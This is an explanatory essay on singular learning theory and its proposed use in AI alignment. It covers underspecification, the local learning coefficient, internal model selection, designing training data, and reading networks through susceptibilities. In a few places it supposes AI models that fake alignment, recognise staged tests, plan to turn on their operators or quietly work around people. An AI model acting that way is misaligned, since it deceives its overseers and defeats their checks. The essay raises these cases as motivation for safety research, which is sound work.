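# Designing Training Data and Reading Trained Weights as Two Halves of AI Alignment

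## How training data becomes behaviour in a neural network

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want it to do. Interpretability is the study of which representations a trained system has learned and which algorithms it runs on them. A small group of researchers, mostly at the non-profit Timaeus, treats the two as halves of one problem. In their view, interpretability works out the internal structure of a trained network, while alignment has to find training data that will produce a desired structure. This view is based on singular learning theory (SLT), a theory of statistical learning that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. Its assumptions are weak enough to cover neural networks.

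### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Changing the weights changes the probabilities it gives for the same text. A training procedure sets the weights automatically, using a score called the loss.

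For a single example, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and 0.11 when it is 0.9. The training loss is the average over the training set. Gradient descent lowers this average by taking a small batch of examples and working out which change in each weight would reduce the loss on them. It moves every weight a little in that direction, then repeats the process with another batch. Because the batches are random, the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

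The training examples come from a source, such as a crawl of the web or a program that prints random strings. Statisticians idealise this source as a probability distribution, the data distribution, and call the average loss over it the population loss. Engineers estimate the population loss by testing the network on examples held back from training. A good score on these examples is evidence that the network will perform well in future, but only on inputs from the same source.

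Most alignment work on language models also acts through the training data. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the SLT group, argues that standard techniques such as fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback all work by altering the effective distribution on which the network trains. Engineers adjust the data and hope that training on it produces the behaviour they want.

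### Equal loss, different behaviour

Two networks can have the same held-out score and still behave differently on other kinds of input. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, attribute this to underspecification, which occurs when a training procedure could return many different predictors with equally good held-out performance. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which can have many solutions. Factors such as the random numbers that set the initial weights determine which predictor training returns, but they have no connection with what the engineer wanted.

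A more familiar failure comes from misleading data. If doctors have drawn ink marks around the skin lesions they judged cancerous, any network that does well on those photographs will use the ink, and every retrained copy will share the fault. Underspecification shows up instead as disagreement among the copies. D'Amour and colleagues looked for this disagreement in systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They changed arbitrary choices such as the random seed while keeping ordinary test performance fixed. In every application, the copies' results differed on purpose-built stress tests.

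In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers (the network design behind current language models) to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training labels perfectly. Under the Nested rule, a string is valid if every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one and no bracket is left open. Under the Equal-Count rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones, in any order. Each of the million training strings satisfies both rules, like `(()())`, or neither, like `(()))`. The rules would disagree on `())(()`, which has three of each bracket but closes one that was never opened.

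All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings like those in the training data. Li and colleagues then tested them on a thousand strings for which the two rules give different answers. These strings were out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike anything in the training data. The networks fell into clusters, one following Equal-Count almost perfectly and one following Nested to a high degree. Single-layer networks never learned nesting. Networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the training settings and the random seed.

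A small third cluster of networks classified new strings as valid if the first symbol was an opening bracket. They cannot have been using that rule on the training strings, because it mislabels half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a circuit left over from early in training, which the networks learned to suppress only on familiar inputs. If they are right, testing on familiar inputs would not have revealed it.

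Language models trained on ordinary text also vary by seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-token probabilities differed between differently seeded models over the course of training. The models converged sharply, then diverged sharply. The larger ones then slowly converged again, but the smaller ones never did. This finding is weaker than the bracket result, because two models can assign different probabilities to the next token while following the same rules.

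### The forward map and its four kinds of structure

If the training loss does not determine what a network will do on new inputs, the explanation has to lie in what the network has learned internally. A full account of where behaviour comes from must therefore follow the forward map, which is the chain from training data, through training, to internal structure and then to behaviour.

SLT researchers break it into four kinds of structure and call the links among them the S4 correspondence. The list comes from Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, who studied a two-layer transformer that predicts the next token of ordinary text. In their case the four look like this:

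- **Structure in the data.** Some tokens tend to follow others, opening brackets call for closing ones, and a phrase that has appeared once in a document tends to appear again.
- **Geometry of the loss landscape.** Picture the loss as a height above every possible setting of the weights. The landscape has valleys, and the valleys differ in shape.
- **Stages of training.** The network first learned pairs of adjacent tokens, then longer and gappier common sequences. Next came attention heads (components that look back at earlier tokens and carry information forward) specialised in the token just before. After them came heads that complete repeated phrases, and then the network settled.
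- **Algorithms in the final weights.** An example is the induction circuit, a set of attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

According to Timaeus, data and architecture determine the landscape, the landscape and the optimiser determine the course of training, and the course of training determines which algorithms the network learns and hence how it generalises. Data is only one of three inputs, so changing it alone gives only partial control over the result. In the bracket experiment, for example, the number of layers decided whether the network could learn nesting at all.

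The four-part scheme is more a research programme than an established result, and Wang and colleagues claim only to have begun carrying it out, for two-layer networks without the usual intermediate processing layers. They found some suggestive links. Two induction heads had nearly the same complexity when measured on general text but different complexities on computer code. When the researchers disabled each head in turn, the one with the higher complexity on code mattered more for repeated patterns full of punctuation and special characters.

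### The posterior, and what makes a model singular

The best-developed mathematics for the middle of this chain describes learning without gradient descent. Its central object is the posterior: the probability distribution over weights, given the training data and a prior (the distribution one starts with before seeing any data). After n training examples,

posterior density at w ∝ prior density at w × exp(−n × training loss at w).

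Bad predictions lower the probability density at a weight setting, and the effect compounds with every example. Probability has to be measured over regions of weights, because one exact setting of millions of real numbers has practically none. A region can have high probability either because it contains weights with very low loss or because it contains an enormous volume of weights with fairly low loss.

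Volume plays a minor part in textbook statistics because textbook models are regular. A model is regular if different parameter settings always give different probability distributions and its Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitively the distribution responds to small parameter changes, is positive definite. The second condition means that a small parameter change in any direction measurably changes the distribution. A model that fails either condition is singular.

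Neural networks are singular, in that different weights can produce the same output. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet explains that with a common type of artificial neuron, one can scale up the incoming weights and scale down the outgoing weights to match without changing the network's output. He finds singularity interesting because different solutions to the same task have different amounts and kinds of this freedom, which mathematicians call degeneracy. Without those differences, he says, singularity would be a boring technicality.

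### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) puts a number on degeneracy. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, derived it from a global quantity of Watanabe's. Take weights at a local minimum of the population loss. Collect all the nearby settings whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the minimum, and call their volume V(ε). Then halve the tolerance. Fewer settings qualify, so the volume shrinks, and the LLC, written λ, is the number of times it halves:

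λ = −log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)], in the limit as ε goes to zero.

V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε to the power λ. One can also read λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify weights whose loss is twice as close to the best achievable loss.

Two toy losses, each with two weights, show how λ can differ. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings within tolerance ε form a disc of area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, the minimum is a cross made of both axes, and many settings near it are within tolerance. Here λ is 1/4, and halving ε removes only about 16% of the area. In a regular model, λ is always half the number of parameters, so it is useless for comparing minima. In a singular model, it can be far lower and varies from solution to solution. Murfet's example for Filan has ten weights and a loss that is a sum of eight squares. Two weights can change without affecting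 the loss, and λ is 4, whereas a regular model with ten weights would have a λ of 5.

Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a real network. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the LLC, λ, by perturbing the trained weights with a noisy version of gradient descent, held near the starting point, and recording how much the loss rises on average. The loss rises less for simpler solutions. When they trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, the estimated LLC was lower and test accuracy was higher. Most of the training losses had fallen to zero, so the LLC could distinguish these networks when the training loss could not.

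The estimates may be inaccurate because the method assumes that the weights are at a minimum, which is hard to verify and probably false in mid-training. Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the values are accurate for transformers, but they expect the ranking of components to hold. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a different measure of local volume, partly to study networks far from any minimum.

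### Internal model selection

Loss and volume come together in a formula of Watanabe's. The free energy of a region is the negative logarithm of its share of the posterior, up to a constant that is the same for every region, so lower free energy means more probability. For a region around a minimum w*, with many samples,

free energy ≈ n × loss(w*) + λ(w*) × ln n.

The first term is the accumulated loss, and a rough argument gives the second. After n samples, the posterior concentrates on weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum, because excess loss is multiplied by n and anything much larger is heavily penalised. The volume of these weights is about n to the power −λ, so its negative logarithm is about λ ln n, which is the second term.

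Suppose a network has two possible solutions, one simple and slightly inaccurate, the other complex and accurate. The penalty for loss grows in proportion to the number of training samples, n, and the penalty for complexity only in proportion to ln n, so the complex solution eventually dominates the posterior. According to Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, the simple solution holds most of the posterior as long as n/ln n is below the difference in LLC divided by the difference in loss. If the simple solution's loss is 0.01 higher per sample and its LLC is 50 lower, that ratio is 5,000, which n/ln n reaches at about 54,500 samples.

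| Samples (n) | Penalty for extra loss (0.01 × n) | Saving from lower LLC (50 × ln n) | Log-odds for the simple solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 345 | +335 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 461 | +361 |
| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | about 0 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 576 | −424 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 691 | −9,309 |

These are natural log-odds, so +361 is effectively certain. The changeover is abrupt. Near the crossing point, each extra sample shifts the log-odds by about 0.009, so the simple solution's share of the two solutions' combined probability falls from 99.99% to 0.01% within about 2,000 samples. The crossing point is less certain than it looks in the table, because the formula omits smaller terms, including the contribution of the prior. If those terms differed by 20 between the two solutions, the crossing point would move by about 2,200 samples.

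This trade-off is called internal model selection. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that it could lead a network to learn a simple shortcut instead of the behaviour its designers intended, if that behaviour, with all its exceptions and fine distinctions, is more complex and the shortcut agrees with it on most training examples. The data can specify the intended behaviour perfectly, in that only that behaviour has the lowest loss, and the posterior can still favour the shortcut if there are too few samples. The formula shows only that this could happen, and it is a conjecture that real shortcuts and real values differ in LLC in this way.

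Training data affects both a solution's loss and its complexity, as measured by the local learning coefficient (LLC). *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers that see pairs of numbers x and y that obey a hidden linear rule, plus noise, and must predict the next y. The hidden rules come from a fixed list of M. A network can memorise the list and work out which rule is in play, or it can use ridge regression, a general method for fitting lines that ignores the list. Memorising always has the lower loss for a finite list, but its advantage shrinks as M grows. The researchers also estimated that the memorising networks' LLC rose with M until it passed that of the ridge solution, although the estimate unexpectedly levelled off above M = 32. Lengthening the list changes only the data, and it shifts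 the balance towards the general method.

When two solutions have equal loss, the first term cancels and only the LLC matters. If their LLCs differ by 50, the log-odds for the simpler solution are 50 × ln n, so more samples of the same kind favour it further. Nested and Equal-Count have equal loss on the bracket data. Neither rule is simpler in itself, because the LLC is a property of a particular set of weights in a particular architecture. Li and colleagues found that weight decay, a standard pressure towards small weights, pushed two-layer networks towards Nested and three-layer networks towards Equal-Count. Wang and Murfet (2026) stress in *Patterning* that the LLC of a given solution also changes with the data distribution, so new data could reverse the ranking even if both rules still fit every example.

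### Posteriors and gradient descent

The theory above describes Bayesian posteriors, but engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A posterior is a distribution over all settings of the weights, given n samples. SGD follows a single path from a random starting point and has no exact counterpart to n. To apply the results to SGD, researchers assume that after a given number of steps it favours roughly the solutions the posterior would favour at some n, and that this n grows as training continues. Wang and Murfet call this match a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support, rather than a theorem, and Murfet told Filan that the assumption currently has no rigorous justification.

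Work outside SLT also gives grounds for expecting some resemblance. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes research on simplified networks in which gradient descent passes close to a series of saddle points, flat spots that are not minima, and finds progressively more complex solutions. But one result of the regression experiment does not match the free energy formula, which implies that ridge regression should always eventually give way to memorising for any finite list of rules. Carroll and colleagues found that with 362 rules or more, their transformers went to the ridge solution and were still there when training ended. They list insufficient training, limited capacity and a real difference between SGD and Bayesian inference as possible reasons, and leave the question open.

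## The claim that interpretability and alignment are paired problems

### Three problems on the same chain

Researchers can work on the forward map in three ways. Prediction means working out what a network will learn from a given dataset. Reading means using a network's trained weights to find out which algorithms it runs. Data design means finding data that will produce a desired structure or behaviour.

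| Problem | What the researcher has | What the researcher wants | In the bracket experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Data, architecture and training settings | The structure and behaviour that training will produce | What share of networks will learn Nested from these million strings? |
| Reading | Trained weights | The algorithm they implement | Does this network check nesting, or does it only count? |
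| Data design | A wanted structure or behaviour | Data that would produce it | Which strings would make nearly every network learn Nested? |

Each problem has a crude solution. Researchers can predict what a dataset will do by training a network on it and running tests. They can read a network by feeding it many inputs and guessing its rule from the outputs. They can design data by trying one dataset after another until a trained network passes the tests. Each attempt requires a full training run, which is trivial for a bracket classifier but very expensive for a large language model. The tests also cover only the inputs that somebody thought to include.

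Data design is prediction in reverse, because the designer uses the same forward map but starts from the output she wants and solves for the input. Reading recovers one stage of the chain (the structure) from another (the weights) and need not involve the training data, so it is not the reverse of either problem. Someone could prove that a network checks nesting without knowing which strings would train another network to do the same.

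If interpretability only means reading trained weights, it is not the inverse of alignment. Calling the two problems a pair requires a reason to think that the measurements that reveal a model's structure also show how data controls it. The SLT group took about two years to find such a reason.

### How the framing developed, 2024 to 2026

Timaeus's first progress update, from February 2024, does not present interpretability and alignment as paired problems. It sets three priorities: developmental interpretability (how structure forms during training), structural generalisation (how internal structure governs the way predictions change when the inputs change) and the geometry of program synthesis (why learning is biased towards some solutions). All three concern predicting and interpreting models, though the update does call interpretability a first step towards the goal of alignment.

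In October 2024 Jesse Hoogland, Timaeus's executive director, told Filan in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* that he hoped SLT might help with safety by showing when a test score predicts behaviour in deployment, or whether a model is planning to turn on its operators. He also said the group was starting to study how the geometry around fixed weights changes with the data used to measure it. He presented this as a way to probe behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and did not mention choosing data.

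The pairing appears in February 2025, in the position paper by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues. They call interpretability "learning to read" and give the name patterning to "learning to write". Timaeus's review of 2024 also uses "Reading" and "Writing" as headings, but it cites the position paper, so the wording dates from 2025. Patterning was then a general aim without a method. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe, mostly as a prediction, how engineers would learn which patterns they were putting into the data and how those patterns affected behaviour, and so gradually move from indirect to direct programming.

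Two months later, *Structural Inference* (2025) made data part of the method for reading networks. It borrows from condensed matter physics the idea that a system's internal structure is whatever causes the patterns in its responses to outside disturbances. Here the disturbances are small changes in the data, and researchers measure how the parts of the network respond.

By September 2025, Hoogland (2025) was describing both interpretability and alignment as inverting a map, though a different map in each case, in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. In interpretability, the map runs from a network's algorithms to the geometry of the loss around its weights, so inverting it means inferring the algorithms from the geometry. In alignment, the map runs from data to algorithms, and he hoped to invert it at least partially. He compared both problems to physics. Interpretability is like striking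 a piece of metal and working out its crystal structure from the sound. Designing data is like starting from the optical and magnetic properties a material should have and deriving the recipe for it.

Wang and Murfet connected the two problems in January 2026, when they called patterning the dual of interpretability. Both use the response matrix, a table of measurements. Researchers look for patterns in it to read structure, and they compute its pseudoinverse to find a change in data, so only data design is now an inversion. Wang and Murfet define interpretability broadly, as understanding how networks generalise from their training data, which includes prediction as well as reading. Their reversal makes sense under that definition, but it would not if interpretability meant only looking at finished weights.

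In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team founded a non-profit called Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). They renamed it Resolution two weeks later because a formal-verification start-up was already called Sequent (Irving, *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). The founders include Murfet, Hoogland and Geoffrey Irving, who had been the Institute's chief scientist. Resolution announced a grant in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

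The founding post by Resolution is more guarded about data design than the earlier texts. SLT is one of several bets, and the founders say that all of them could fail. They think that a good enough understanding of training data and optimisation could rule out some bad outcomes in advance, but they are not aiming for a complete theory. They also write that SLT might supply "the knobs" without their settings, meaning that it could show when to intervene in training to have the most influence, but not what the resulting behaviour should be. For that they look to scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check, for instance by having models debate each other.

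This claim is narrower than the one Hoogland made nine months earlier, that alignment is about choosing the right data and "That's it." In the 2026 account, data design begins only after somebody has specified a target. Resolution's *Thousand-dimensional structure* proposes finding simple structure that emerges in pretraining and controlling it through later training, but it warns against interventions that accidentally hide bad behaviour elsewhere in the model.

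### The argument in four premises

The case for the whole programme is still the one in the position paper. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that alignment requires an understanding of how data shape structure and generalisation. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. Current alignment methods act by shaping the training data.
2. The data do not determine which solution a network learns.
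3. A network's internal structure decides how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs.
4. The link from data to structure is lawful enough to learn.

The first three are reasons to think the understanding is needed, and the fourth is a reason to think it can be obtained. The fourth could be false even if the others are true.

### Current alignment methods act by shaping data

This is close to right as a description of practice. Hoogland points out that engineers use the same few algorithms to make models capable and to align them. Next-token prediction is called pretraining when the data is internet text, and instruction tuning when the data is examples of helpful conduct. Reinforcement learning produces a reasoning model when the reward comes from an automatic checker of mathematics and code, and it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback when the reward comes from a learned model of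 human preferences.

An audience member asked Hoogland why data should matter more than the architecture or the optimiser. He replied that the same architecture trained on very different datasets yields completely different models, and that different architectures trained on the same data often learn very similar representations.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the change in data is huge and the change in architecture is modest (he assumes a sufficiently expressive architecture and an optimiser that starts from a sensible point). Alignment often requires telling apart models trained on nearly or exactly the same data. In those cases the other inputs can determine the outcome, as the number of layers, the weight decay and the seed did for the bracket networks. Similar representations would not have determined the outcome either, since the networks agreed on almost every familiar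 string. Wang and Murfet's own theory takes the architecture, the data distribution and the prior as inputs.

Reward design is harder to fit in. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer and then trains on it as an ordinary example, with the update multiplied by the reward. A reward of 2 therefore counts as including the answer twice in the training data, and a reward of 0 counts as leaving it out. In this sense, rewards weight data. But the usual versions subtract an average reward first, which gives below-average answers a negative weight, and a dataset can't include an example a negative number of times.

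The bigger difficulty is that in reinforcement learning the model's own actions generate the data, so the data change as the model changes. The forward map becomes a loop, and the designer chooses an environment and a scoring rule rather than the examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this and call for new theory to handle it, partly because they expect reinforcement learning to play a much larger part in future training. Hoogland did not discuss the subject in his talk.

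Hoogland also told his questioner that alignment in practice will consist of deep learning plus decisions about data, so people had better understand those decisions. In other words, data are the control that engineers mostly use. That is enough for the argument, as long as nobody concludes from it that data are the deciding cause of the result.

### The data leave the solution open

The bracket networks are a clear example of underdetermination, and D'Amour and colleagues found it in practical systems through stress tests. The obvious response is to collect better data. If the training data includes enough strings like `())(()` labeled as invalid, Equal-Count no longer fits. On this view, underdetermination is a defect of particular datasets that engineers should repair as they find it.

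This works when somebody knows the rival solutions. The designers of the bracket task knew both rules beforehand because they had built the data around them. Nobody has a list of the rival solutions for a language model. Hoogland's example of a hard case is a model that only pretends to be aligned. In training it behaves exactly as an aligned model would, so only examples from situations where it stops pretending would separate the two. Engineers can try to stage such situations, but a capable enough model might recognise that they are staged.

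Even data that single out the intended behaviour may not be enough to produce it. Internal model selection can favour a simpler solution with slightly higher loss for a while, and training may stop before the model moves to the lower-loss one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that engineers often prune or quantise a finished model (delete some weights, or store them less precisely) to run it on a phone or a robot. This trades accuracy for simplicity, and they expect it to make the problem worse.

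Another objection comes from evidence that the group uses elsewhere. Hoogland defends the importance of data by saying that networks with different architectures converge on the same representations. If they do, then perhaps the data do determine the solution once networks are large enough. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite this kind of convergence as a reason for optimism about interpretability, while noting that some work points the other way. The group can claim both that networks converge and that the data don't determine the solution only if networks agree in some respects and differ in others. Plausibly, they agree on the broad features of common inputs and differ on rare inputs, where the data do little to constrain them. Nobody has shown that the disagreements that matter for safety are of this kind, though the bracket networks fit the description.

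### Internal structure decides behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

The weights and the input determine what a network does, apart from deliberate randomness in choosing outputs, so in one sense the premise must be true. It becomes interesting when "structure" means a description short enough for a person to use, such as "this network checks nesting". The premise is then that this short description predicts what the network will do on inputs that were not in its training data.

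Such descriptions can leave out important mechanisms. For example, a description of the first-symbol bracket networks based on their activity on familiar strings could have missed the leftover circuit that may explain their answers to new ones. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues generally expect networks to contain something more like a collection of partial programs and rules of thumb than tidy algorithms, and they say there is still no mathematical account of how internal structure relates to generalisation.

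SLT has an exact result about generalisation, but only for the easy case, where new examples come from the same source as the training data. For a Bayesian learner with many samples, the expected excess loss on these examples is about λ/n, where λ is the learning coefficient and n is the number of samples. With a λ of 50 and 10,000 samples, that is about 0.005 per example. Hoogland describes this as solving generalisation within the training distribution, but puts "solves" in quotation marks because of the technical conditions.

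For other distributions he proposes an approximation. Mix a small fraction h of new data into the old, and write the average value of some property of the model as

value at h ≈ value at 0 + h × (rate of change at 0) + terms in h², h³ and so on.

The rate of change is a susceptibility, which researchers can estimate without retraining. If h is 0.01, the first two terms may well be enough. If a deployment consists entirely of new kinds of input, h is 1, and the later terms can be as large as the first. Hoogland responds that physicists seldom need to go far beyond the second-order term, and hopes the same will be true of deep learning. The premise is best supported for familiar inputs and small shifts, but alignment researchers worry most about large shifts.

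Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also cite work showing that a little further training can undo safety fine-tuning. They infer that the fine-tuning produced shallow structure and left the core of the model unchanged. They may be right, but a little further training might undo any recently learned behaviour just as easily, in which case the finding would have no special connection with safety. Testing this would require comparing how easily further training undoes safety training and an equal amount of training on something harmless.

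### The link from data to structure is lawful enough to learn

The best evidence comes from simple systems. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite Saxe and colleagues (2018), who studied deep linear networks. These have many layers but can compute only linear functions, which makes their training simple enough to analyse. They learn the strongest patterns linking inputs to outputs first and most robustly. Other theorists have found something similar in extremely wide networks. Small language models also learn pairs of adjacent tokens first, then longer sequences, then induction, so networks do seem to progress roughly from strong, shallow regularities to subtler ones.

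An order of this kind could help a designer, who might strengthen a wanted pattern so that the network learns it sooner. It is also a problem, because some patterns that nobody wants a model to act on run all through real data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give the example of a model that learns how poor human decisions are compared with its own. It might then work around people without openly contradicting them. Deleting a few documents would do little to remove a pattern that so much of the data supports.

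A bracket network retrained with a new seed may learn the other rule, so no strict law can predict a network's structure from its data and settings. These can at most determine how likely each structure is. A law about those likelihoods would still be very useful if it let an engineer raise the share of networks with a wanted structure from 30% to 99%. For a single very large model, she would still want to check which structure it had learned.

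Hoogland argues that the laws might be simple enough to find. Biologists describe an embryo's development as a series of forks where cells commit to one fate or another. Twenty two-way forks lead to more than a million (2²⁰) possible end states, but a biologist needs to understand only the twenty forks. If networks develop in the same way, studying the transitions is much less work than studying the end states.

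The arithmetic depends on the forks being few, distinct and similar across branches. Small networks provide some evidence of distinct stages. But Timaeus wrote in its 2024 update that the stages may take many training steps, and that it did not expect all structure to form during them. Murfet told Filan in May 2024 that the group had found stages in language models with about three million parameters. He said it was still unclear whether the stages matter in very large models, though he thought there was a reasonable case that they do.

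### Whether gradient descent follows the posterior

The group uses posteriors for two purposes. No one has proven that posteriors match gradient descent, and this matters much more for one purpose than for the other.

To read a network, researchers sample weights close to the trained ones and record how the loss varies. This use of the posterior doesn't depend on how training reached those weights, though it does assume that the local geometry reflects the network's algorithm, which is a separate hypothesis. To design data, researchers assume that if new data raise a solution's share of the posterior, gradient descent will find that solution more often. If gradient descent favours solutions for some other reason, the design can fail even when every measurement was accurate. Data design is therefore less secure than reading, which could work even if data design does not.

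Mingard and colleagues (2021), whom Wang and Murfet cite, found evidence for a resemblance. They trained networks many times on the same data, counted how often gradient descent arrived at each set of test predictions, and compared these frequencies with estimates of each set's Bayesian probability. The two were strongly correlated, although the optimiser's settings also had some effect. This is encouraging, but it concerns outputs on fairly simple classification tasks and is only weak evidence about which circuits form in a language model.

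Carroll and colleagues' regression experiment gives more direct evidence about the order in which solutions appear. For lists of intermediate length, their transformers moved towards ridge regression first and memorised the list later. Internal model selection and the research on saddle points both predict this order, so the order alone does not favour the Bayesian explanation. Predicting when the switch happens would be a better test.

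Wang and Murfet cite their own experiments as further support. They used posterior quantities to choose changes in the data, then trained by gradient descent and checked for the predicted effects. This is the right sort of test because it applies the assumption to the task that depends on it. They tested a language model with three million parameters and small bracket classifiers.

There are also principled reasons for doubt. The posterior weighs a region by its loss and volume, whether or not gradient descent can easily reach it from a typical starting point. The posterior also depends only on the total loss over all the samples, which is the same in any order, while a network trained by gradient descent can end up somewhere else if the same examples arrive in a different sequence. Yet Hoogland talks of designing curricula and adjusting the data over the course of training. If reordering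 the same examples changed the final network, the posterior over the full dataset would not capture that effect.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by computing a new local posterior at each stage, centred on the current weights and using the data from that stage. This would describe the neighbourhood of the current weights at every stage, but would not by itself explain how training moves from one neighbourhood to the next.

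Murfet told Filan that the theory has limits even for Bayesian learning. Its formulas hold as the number of samples grows without bound, and smaller terms that nobody has worked out could in principle prevent the predicted jumps between solutions. He and his colleagues were sceptical until they saw such jumps in toy systems. Since then, according to Timaeus's review of 2024, the group has extended its measurements to models with billions of parameters, often needing only a few hundred samples. This is encouraging for reading trained weights, but it does not show that gradient descent at that scale finds the solutions that Bayesian learning would.

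### Two opposing views

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss two objections to their conclusion. One is that trial and error will be enough, as it has been for nearly all of machine learning so far. They reply that tinkerers developed steam engines until higher pressures and temperatures led to fatal accidents and made a theory of heat necessary. Hoogland describes a boat's boiler that exploded at Norwich in 1817 and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee then recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. But those were practical fixes, and thermodynamics came decades later, so someone who favors trial and error could cite the same accident. The stronger argument against relying on trial and error is that engineers learned from a great many boilers, while some failures of a very powerful AI system might not leave anyone a second attempt. Resolution's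 founders make a version of this argument when they say they want grounds for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligent system.

The other view is that this understanding is out of reach, and that people would do better to work on policy and on safeguards around deployed models. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that interpretability researchers have already found rich, recognisable structure in large language models with fairly simple techniques, and that larger models may be easier to interpret than small ones. They concede that the degree of understanding safety requires may quite plausibly be unattainable. Their last example is Arthur Eddington, who wrote in 1926 about how astronomers could learn what happens inside a star, where no telescope can see. Astronomers have since worked out a great deal about the interiors of stars, which makes this a good precedent for reading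 trained weights, but it is not a precedent for designing training data because nobody has made a star to specification.

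## Reading internal structure by measuring responses to data

### Structural Bayesianism

The SLT group reads a trained network by measuring how its parts respond to small changes in the training data. This works only if the responses depend on the network's algorithm. The underlying hypothesis, which Murfet and Troiani (2025) call structural Bayesianism in *Programs as Singularities*, is that the shape of the posterior around a set of weights reflects how those weights compute their outputs, and not only which outputs they give.

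They reason that a small change in the weights is also a small change in the algorithm. Some of these changes don't affect the outputs, and others have effects that cancel when combined. How the parts of the algorithm fit together determines which changes do which. It also determines the shape of the nearby loss landscape, so two algorithms that compute the same function can lie in valleys of different shapes.

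Murfet and Troiani worked this out for Turing machines, which are idealised computers whose programs are tables of instructions. They imagined a second machine that runs the program but sometimes misreads an instruction, and they treated the probability of each misreading as a weight. One of their programs, which accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A, can be misread in 30 ways. When the program runs for two steps on short strings, 24 of these misreadings have no effect on the loss to second order, and two combinations of the other six cancel out, so the loss curves upwards in only four independent directions. One of these directions is an error in the instruction for reading an A while in the accepting state, an instruction the program clearly needs.

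This result does not carry over automatically to neural networks. Murfet and Troiani chose their error model so that each error would correspond to a step of the computation, and they expect that most other ways of making programs continuous would not give such a precise relation. Nobody designed neural network weights to have this correspondence, so for networks the hypothesis has to be tested by experiment.

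### Measuring one attention head

The posterior of even a small language model has millions of dimensions, so researchers summarise it with observables. An observable is a function of the weights, and its posterior average serves as one coordinate of internal structure. For an attention head, researchers freeze every weight outside the head at its trained value, vary the weights inside it, and record how far the loss rises:

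φ(w) = L(w) − L(w*), with only the head's weights free to move.

Here L is the population loss and w* is the trained setting. The average of φ is closely related to the head's own local learning coefficient (LLC). Other observables are possible, but *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) always uses the loss on some dataset. This makes the method similar to influence functions, an older tool for tracing predictions back to training examples.

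Next comes a change in the data. Suppose the training text is a general mixture with loss L, and the new text is computer code with loss L′. If code replaces a share h of the mixture, the loss becomes

L_h(w) = L(w) + h × ΔL(w), where ΔL(w) = L′(w) − L(w).

The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the observable's posterior average changes as h increases from zero, divided by a constant:

χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩_h/dh, at h = 0.

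The angle brackets denote an average over the posterior, n is the number of samples, and β is a constant that researchers set to control how heavily the posterior penalises loss.

Measuring χ directly would require sampling from two slightly different posteriors and subtracting two noisy averages. Baker and colleagues, in *Structural Inference*, prove a formula that avoids this. The average is a ratio of two integrals over the weights:

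⟨φ⟩_h = ∫ φ(w) exp(−nβL_h(w)) prior(w) dw ÷ ∫ exp(−nβL_h(w)) prior(w) dw.

Differentiating either exponential with respect to h brings down a factor of −nβΔL(w). At h = 0, the numerator contributes −nβ⟨φΔL⟩ to the derivative. The denominator contributes nβ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩, with the opposite sign because it is underneath. Adding the two and dividing by nβ gives

χ = −(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩) = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

Every average on the right-hand side is taken over the original posterior, so researchers can calculate the response to new data without training on it. They only need to know whether φ and ΔL tend to rise and fall together as the weights fluctuate.

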